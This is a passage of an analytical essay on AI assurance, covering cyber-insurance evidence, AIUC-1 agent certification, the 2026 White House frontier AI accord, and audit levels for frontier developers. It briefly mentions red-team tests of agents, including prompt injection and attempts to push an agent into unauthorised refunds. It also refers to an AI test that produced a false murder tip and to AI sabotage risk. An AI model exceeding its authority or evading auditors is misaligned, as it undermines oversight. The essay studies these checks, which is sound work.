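Hardening ranked first by a wide margin, although insurers had been asking more about other measures. But the ratio is too large to be the effect of hardening alone. If the overall event rate applies to the same companies, the ratio implies that about 8% of companies with hardening had an event, compared with 45% of those without it. Only one company in 25 lacked hardening. A company that doesn't control the settings on its own computers probably neglects much else, and the ratio also reflects that neglect.

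This is confounding, in which some other difference between the two groups explains part of the result. The table has more signs of it. Fixing high-severity flaws quickly had a higher ratio than fixing critical flaws quickly, even though critical flaws are more serious. This is probably because a company that fixes even the less urgent flaws within a week is well run in general.

Companies that required multi-factor authentication for administrators had slightly more events than those that did not, with a ratio of 0.85. This may be because companies that attackers often target are more likely to adopt it, since the extra check itself is unlikely to cause break-ins. Companies that also required it for remote logins and sensitive data had fewer events, with a ratio of 1.44. *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) showed more generally how simple correlations can produce spurious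 results about security.

Marsh McLennan acknowledged that it considered each control in isolation and that the ratios can't be multiplied together. It also has a commercial interest, since it arranges insurance and advises clients on these controls. One of its newer analyses found a much smaller effect for a different practice. Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious cyber event, according to Shapefin's *Marsh McLennan Research Finds Cyber Incident Response Planning Reduces Breach Likelihood*. Rehearsals do little to keep intruders out, so the difference may come from faster containment or, again, from better management.

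### Products and housekeeping

One broker's data from one year could easily mislead, so it helps to see which results recur across studies. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities, that linked security controls to outcomes at real organisations facing real attackers, and extracted 128 results. Because the studies measured different things in different ways, Woods and Seymour compared which controls ranked highest within each study instead of averaging the numbers.

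Giving attackers less to attack, for example by hardening systems or closing unused network connections, was consistently the most effective measure. Installing security updates promptly came second. In data from the insurer Coalition, companies running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim.

Monitoring and endpoint detection were also associated with fewer incidents, but the evidence did not favour any particular kind of monitoring or product. Multi-factor authentication stopped 99% of account break-ins in a Microsoft study, but was much less effective at protecting whole organisations in Marsh's data. Woods and Seymour suspect this is because companies roll it out unevenly.

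Some security products were associated with more losses. Coalition found that customers with Fortinet devices exposed to the internet were three times as likely to claim, and the ratings company BitSight found 2.6 times as many ransomware incidents among companies running Pulse Secure software. Both products give staff remote access to a company's network. A protective product can give attackers a way in, as Capital One's misconfigured firewall did. These findings are correlations too, and neither study shows that switching products would have made a customer safer.

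A company's size can explain more of its cyber risk than its security measures do. In one study of web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, while dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

Most of the industry studies came from companies with something to sell, and the review also listed Coalition as an affiliation. But Woods and Seymour point out that the best-supported measures are hard to turn into a product because an IT team can carry them out using free public guidance. That makes commercial bias a less likely explanation for the ranking.

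A buyer can reasonably conclude from these studies that EDR, administrator-rights software and a monitoring service are worth considering, and that configuring and updating existing systems works at least as well. The studies did not cover guardrails for AI agents. For the kettle shop's agent, the closest equivalent to hardening would be removing permissions it doesn't need and allowing refunds only to the original card.

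Cyber insurance therefore supports part of the argument. Insurers made companies adopt controls, and claims data corrected some of the insurers' assumptions about which controls mattered most. But this evidence doesn't show that insurers can identify the better of two competing products, which they would need to do to reward a guardrail that works well over one that only does well in demonstrations.

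### AIUC and its standard

AIUC is a San Francisco start-up that raised $15 million in 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that AIUC ties the price and availability of insurance to audit results, so that safer agents get better terms. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurers track where things go wrong and can often require customers to take certain steps before certification.

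Those steps are in AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, counts 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory and half dependent on what the agent does. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, an AI voice company certified under AIUC-1.

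AIUC first identifies gaps in the applicant's safeguards, and the applicant fixes them. AIUC then attacks the live agent with thousands of simulated cases modelled on real incidents, including prompt injection, invented answers and misuse of tools. An outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent passes. The process takes four to eight weeks. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and an auditor reviews all the controls every year.

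AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, gives an example close to the kettle shop's problem, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The controls restrict the agent to approved tools, limit the size or number of its transactions and record every tool use. The company can also require a person to approve sensitive actions. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. This test comes much closer to measuring harm than a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

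AIUC also accredits the auditors, the first of which was Schellman, a cybersecurity auditor. BSI now audits operational controls for the scheme, and Sensiba has provisional accreditation. In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which sets the SOC 2 criteria, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The institute's support may make the scheme more familiar to companies that already ask suppliers for SOC 2 reports.

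Certified companies include ElevenLabs and Fieldguide (2026), an audit software company that passed in May 2026. KPMG, the accounting firm, has also had an agent certified, and lists Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other holders.

Certification makes a company eligible for insurance but does not insure it. ElevenLabs announced that it was the first company with a policy backed by AIUC-1, after its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. It did not publish the premium, the limit on payouts or the number of tests its agents failed. Even if the agents passed every test, they could still fail against about 1 in 2,000 similar attacks, and attackers may try other kinds.

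NBC News reports that AIUC's policies cover up to $50 million in losses from AI agents, including those from false answers, leaked data and intellectual property infringement. If the kettle shop's agent promised a customer a discount that didn't exist, the shop might be able to claim for the loss.

A buyer still has to check which agent was certified. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the applicant decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. The applicant also chooses its auditor. A shop that builds its own agent on ElevenLabs' platform starts with up to 75% of the requirements met, according to ElevenLabs, but it has to get its own certificate, and the remaining requirements could easily include those that apply to its refund tool.

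### Other policies, and policies that exclude AI

AIUC has competitors. According to GARP, an association of risk managers, the Toronto company Armilla offers liability insurance and a reinsurer-backed performance guarantee that AI vendors can give their customers. The guarantee is closer than the insurance to what Akerlof had in mind, because the seller promises that the product will perform. Testudo, a start-up backed by the insurance market Lloyd's of London, sells AI cover and helps customers find their weak points (Ross, 2026). CFC, an established insurer, has been adding explicit AI wording to its existing policies, including its intellectual property policy in September 2026 (Recamara, 2026).

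Many businesses may already have some cover for AI losses without knowing it, because older policies often neither include nor exclude them. The industry calls this "silent" cover. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that it is concentrated in cyber, directors' liability, general liability and technology policies. Insurers could have to pay for losses that they never factored into their premiums.

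Some insurers exclude AI from their coverage. Insure Your Agent, a website for small businesses, describes standard wording, available since January 2026, that removes AI claims from general liability policies. It also describes a broad AI exclusion by the insurer W.R. Berkley for directors' liability. An exclusion gives customers a reason to be careful, because they would bear the whole loss. But it gives them no guidance on which monitor to buy, and nobody collects the claims data that might eventually provide it.

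*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, calls this "regulating by withdrawal". It cites the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, which found that generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable and strained five more. The most basic problem was that insurers can't see which models their customers run or what they use them for. AIUC's inspections address this problem directly, at least for customers willing to go through them.

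### Objections and insurers' replies

Insurers have few AI claims to learn from. AIUC argues that testing can provide some of the missing evidence. But a test measures how often attacks succeed, and a premium also depends on how often attackers try and how much each success costs. If testing shows that 0.1% of attacks on an agent succeed, and each success costs $50,000, the expected annual loss is $500 with ten attempts a year and $50,000 with 1,000.

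AIUC's study *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose co-authors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, proposes that insurers collect data on incidents. The proposal is partly modelled on the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists studied malpractice claims to learn what had injured patients. AIUC has separately asked financial institutions to classify incidents and near misses in a common way and to record which control prevented or limited the loss. If companies shared such records, buyers would have some of the best evidence yet on which tools work. That evidence would take years to accumulate, and companies may be reluctant to report near misses that nobody else noticed.

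Many customers may also have losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million, and has $20 million to pay claims. If the losses are independent, it will run out of money less than once in 600 years on average. If every shop uses the same model and one flaw affects them all, it will owe $1 billion once in 100 years on average and nothing in the other years. The average yearly loss is $10 million in both cases. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 showed that one supplier's mistake can affect thousands of companies in a morning.

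AIUC recommends tracking how many institutions depend on the same model, platform or data source, and how long each would need to stop and reverse an agent's mistakes. An insurer could then limit its exposure to any one model. This seems workable for customers the insurer inspects, but less so for silent cover in old policies, because the insurer doesn't know which models those customers use. Spreading customers across models would also help less if the same attack works on several models.

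Competition between insurers could weaken their requirements, because an insurer that demands expensive tests may lose customers to one that only asks five questions. The lax insurer will attract careless customers and eventually face more claims, but if large claims are rare, it can collect premiums for years first. Klein and Leffler's dishonest seller benefits in the same way when buyers are slow to discover the dishonesty.

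AIUC has its own version of this problem because it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that lenient certification would cost AIUC money because it would directly bear losses on the agents it certified.

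The strength of this reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Kvist told VentureBeat in 2025 that large insurers' balance sheets would back the policies. If those insurers pay most of the claims, they have a stronger reason than AIUC to insist on strict tests, but they would need to check AIUC's work to know whether the tests are strict. AIUC could strengthen its reply by publishing the share of losses it pays itself.

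Some harms are too large for these policies. AIUC's study estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, 2,000 times the maximum payout of an AIUC policy, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. A company with $5 million in assets also has little financial reason to insure against causing $1 billion of harm, because it would go bankrupt long before paying the full amount.

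For such cases, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests special liability rules, government support, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens. It also suggests a mutual, an insurer that the leading AI developers would own together. A mutual is attractive because each developer would help pay for the others' failures, and so would have a reason to ask how carefully they test. Government support might be the only way to cover the largest losses, but if taxpayers pay for the worst outcomes, insurers have less reason to prevent them.

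## Outside auditors for frontier AI developers

Certificates and insurance policies for AI agents cover what the kettle shop or its supplier has built. But the agent's behaviour also depends on a language model that another company trained, and the shop cannot inspect that company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that an audit of a business that builds on a model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model as well. The paper defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Few companies develop such systems. In 2026 the White House and several American states began asking for outside audits of them, although nobody had settled who was qualified to do the work.

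### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a two-page voluntary accord. The text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) asks each company for four layers of controls. The company monitors what its models can do and makes sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" then assesses the same thing, and a committee of the board receives all their reports.

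The outside auditor checks whether the controls "are operating as intended". As with a SOC 2 report, the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a developer plans to review one in every 1,000 transcripts of its models' test runs, an auditor could confirm that it does so and issue a favourable report, even though the other 999 go unread. Likewise, controls that perfectly enforced Anthropic's rules for its web test would still have let through the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

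The September text had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out those the companies agreed when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each have until 31 December to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have held the board committee's first review by then.

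The auditor is therefore due a month before the standards are. An experienced auditor could help a company write better standards, but would then be checking work it had contributed to. The December wording also describes a slightly different job from the September text. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". That could mean watching the models continuously, whereas a single assessment of the company's controls could satisfy the September text.

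Stan points out that auditors have no set deadline for finishing their work. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the accord has no clear penalty for missing a date and doesn't define the "critical areas" that the controls must cover. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding". Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

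The FTC might still be able to act against a developer that advertised an audit and never had one, as it acted against TRUSTe over missed reviews. It would have much more trouble acting against a developer that hired an auditor on time but gave the auditor very little to examine.

The Jerusalem Post's report of the December meeting named no auditor that any of the six had hired. Anthropic and OpenAI already work with outside evaluators. Because the September text accepts an "auditor or evaluator", a company could perhaps meet the deadline by extending an existing contract.

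### Laws in three states

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The act also covers what auditors can see, how long records must be kept and what the developer must publish. Under the accord, by contrast, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board.

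Developers in Illinois must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and update it yearly. The auditor can check the company against this plan. But each developer writes its own plan, and a vague plan is easier to follow than a precise one.

*Column* (Bramwell, 2026), an opinion piece about the Illinois law, objects that it requires an audit while describing "a profession that does not exist". California and Virginia have started by working on rules for auditors. One new Californian law, SB 813, requires a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for auditors. Another, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, and its legislators could consider a bill in early 2027. Much of the detail about auditors'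 qualifications is still to come, even by the account of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws and advised on some of these, and so has reason to present them favourably.

If a state requires audits before it licenses auditors, developers may have to hire whoever is available. If it licenses auditors first, developers can go unaudited for years while committees work on licensing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tries to avoid this choice. It requires developers that sign it to have independent outside evaluations, but only if they can find qualified assessors. This condition is realistic, though it gives developers little reason to search hard.

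### The objection from Schellman

Avani Desai runs Schellman, the security assessor that became AIUC's first accredited auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls the accord encouraging but objects that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both comply with the accord using assessments of very different quality.

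She gives the example of a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. Readers should doubt the firm's objectivity if it also helped to design the controls. Customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system even if the scope left out major risks. It is harder when an evaluator finds a serious flaw and the developer disputes it or asks for a narrower scope, because an evaluator who hopes for another contract next year may give way.

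Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts, independent reviews of auditors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses, so it would gain if such rules excluded competitors. Her account of the gap is still accurate. She also concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals automatically have the skills to assess every part of an AI system, which is less convenient for her firm than calling only for accreditation would have been.

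### Who could do the work

Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations dedicated to testing frontier models have only a few hundred full-time staff between them. METR has between 21 and 50 and Apollo Research between 15 and 20, while Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has more than 100 technical staff. Most private evaluators are specialised non-profits. For example, Apollo looks for deceptive behaviour and SecureBio assesses biological risks.

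Security assessors are far more numerous. They know how to check who can log in to a server, and some leading developers already buy SOC 2 reports from them. Fewer know how to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Accounting firms are used to reviewing records and interviewing staff at reluctant companies. None of these groups could do a full audit alone, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire the others and take responsibility for the result. Who owns a tool can also matter. OpenAI is buying Promptfoo, so it could hardly present the tool as an independent check on its own models.

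There is decent evidence that outside evaluators find safety problems. British and American government testers have identified some in models before release, which the developers then fixed. But most evaluators get only the access an ordinary customer has. Developers often negotiate confidential contracts and have a lot of influence over when a test happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish.

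Philanthropists and the developers themselves pay for most of this work. An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still depends on that developer for access to its next model. An organisation whose staff and reputation depend on testing new models early has a reason to soften its criticism.

The usual rules for accountants are also hard to apply to so few clients. Financial auditors typically treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An auditor that worked only for the six signatories and earned the same from each would get 16.7% of its income from each client, which is above even the 15% limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client. Many experts in the field also own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead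 auditors from holding such shares directly and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit could mean three weeks of sending prompts to one model or several years of work inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. The table gives a simplified version.

| Level | What the auditor can see | Example of a conclusion | What could still escape |
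| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | We found no evidence that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, months | Some of the inner workings of key systems, records of incidents and decisions, and staff in several departments | We repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its rules for this release | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs; skilled fraud |
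| AAL-3, several years | All models, training data and computing records, with authority to examine anything | The company has trained no undisclosed model above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring tools or the hardware |
| AAL-4, continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware samples and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company kept to the agreed limits even if it tried hard to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

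At the first two levels, an auditor can find mistakes and carelessness but has to assume the company isn't lying. At AAL-3 the auditor can catch most concealment, and AAL-4 is meant to expose even a company determined to deceive the auditor. The paper borrows the AAL-4 standard from arms control and suggests that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

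The levels also differ in how much of the company they cover. An accurate audit of one model can still mislead people about the developer, which may have a less restricted version that only its staff use, or may loosen a filter the week after the audit ends. For example, an AAL-1 audit of Anthropic's public chatbot would probably have missed the test that produced the false murder tip, because the test was an internal experiment.

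AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had reached when the paper appeared in January 2026. The paper cited METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks as one of the first examples. METR had read the unredacted report, so it could tell the public whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. The paper projected that AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of 2026. It described AAL-3 as possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The accord doesn't refer to any such scale, so a signatory could keep its promise with an AAL-1 audit or something weaker.

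Finding enough qualified people would probably be harder than paying for the audits. The paper's very uncertain estimates are $300,000–600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. At $1 million each, AAL-2 audits of all six signatories would cost $6 million, a trivial sum for companies of this size.

The paper also sets conditions. Auditors should choose their own methods and be able to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. Developers must not keep the test questions or train models on them, or the next audit will be worthless. A certificate should lapse when the system changes materially. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do. To oversee the auditors, the paper proposes a body like the one America created for accountants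 after the Enron scandal, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Without such conditions, audits could become a "checkbox exercise", according to the paper. Several of its authors work for organisations that might win business from more auditing, including METR, Apollo and AIUC, though the paper notes that not all of them endorse every claim. A bigger weakness is that the table describes what each level should detect, but nobody seems to have tested whether it does. One test would be to plant known faults at a willing developer and count how many an AAL-1 team and an AAL-2 team each find.

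### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Developers have good reasons to limit auditors' access. Stolen weights could be worth billions of dollars, and an auditor's laptop may be easier to break into than the developer's servers. Evaluators also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model to answer them. But in an ordinary test, the evaluator has to send its questions to the developer's computers in readable form.

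In 2026 AVERI, the non-profit where Miles Brundage works, tried a way round this. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini in which Google never saw the questions and AVERI never received the model's weights. The test relied partly on hardware attestation, in which a chip certifies which program it is running, and partly on agreed rules about which code each side could hide. AVERI still had to trust Google for some steps, but the method makes cheating on the questions harder and could remove one of the better excuses for refusing a test. It doesn't help with the parts of an audit that involve reading memos or asking staff what happened.

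### What happened when factories stopped paying their auditors

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each plant had to get a yearly pollution audit from an auditor it chose and paid. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants. About half of the plants, picked at random, moved to a new audit system.

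The new system assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly. Soon after some of the visits, a separate team of engineers repeated the measurements at the same plant, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

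Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true share was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so incompetence alone does not explain the false reports under the old one.

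The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Because the researchers changed the assignment, the payment and the checking together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

### Which parts could transfer

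Central payment looks the easiest to copy. The six signatories could pay into a fund by a fixed formula, and a body they don't control could hire the auditors. Brundage and colleagues also mention payment by insurers, regulators or the businesses that use the models. They don't recommend one, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 they would require that the money come from someone other than the developer. A fund would not give auditors the access they need. A Gujarati auditor needed to get to a chimney with standard equipment, but an AI auditor needs the developer's engineers to explain how things work. A law, or a contract that the developer couldn't cancel after a bad report, would have to require the developer to cooperate.

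Random assignment would be more awkward. With a few hundred specialists and a handful of clients, a draw could easily send a team of biologists to examine a security problem. A new auditor also needs months to learn how a developer works, and developers may object to a firm that has just seen a rival's secrets. A lottery might work if it chose only the lead auditor, every few years, from a short list of qualified teams. Much of the benefit probably comes from not letting the developer choose its auditor, and an independent body could make that choice without a lottery.

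Back-checks may be the most valuable part because they would give evidence about the auditors themselves. A second team could repeat a sample of the first team's tests without the first team knowing in advance which ones. The developer would have to preserve the exact version of the model and its settings, since a different result might otherwise only mean that the model had changed. It would also have to give more outsiders access, though methods like AVERI's could reduce the risk of doing so. Interviews and judgements about a company's safety culture are much harder to repeat than a smoke reading.

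In Gujarat, the state had also set a numerical limit for each pollutant, so an honest auditor knew what counted as a violation, and the regulator could punish a plant that exceeded it. Changing how auditors are paid cannot supply either of these. The accord leaves each company to write its own minimum standards and has no clear penalties. More truthful audits might still influence customers, insurers and boards, but the experiment is not evidence that developers would respond to them as the factories did.

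Six developers are too few for a similar experiment. There are many more potential clients for New York's hiring-bias audits and for the certificates for AI agents, and those companies also choose their own auditors. A city or an insurer could assign and pay the auditors for a random half of the companies, send a second team to repeat some of the tests, and see whether the reports changed.
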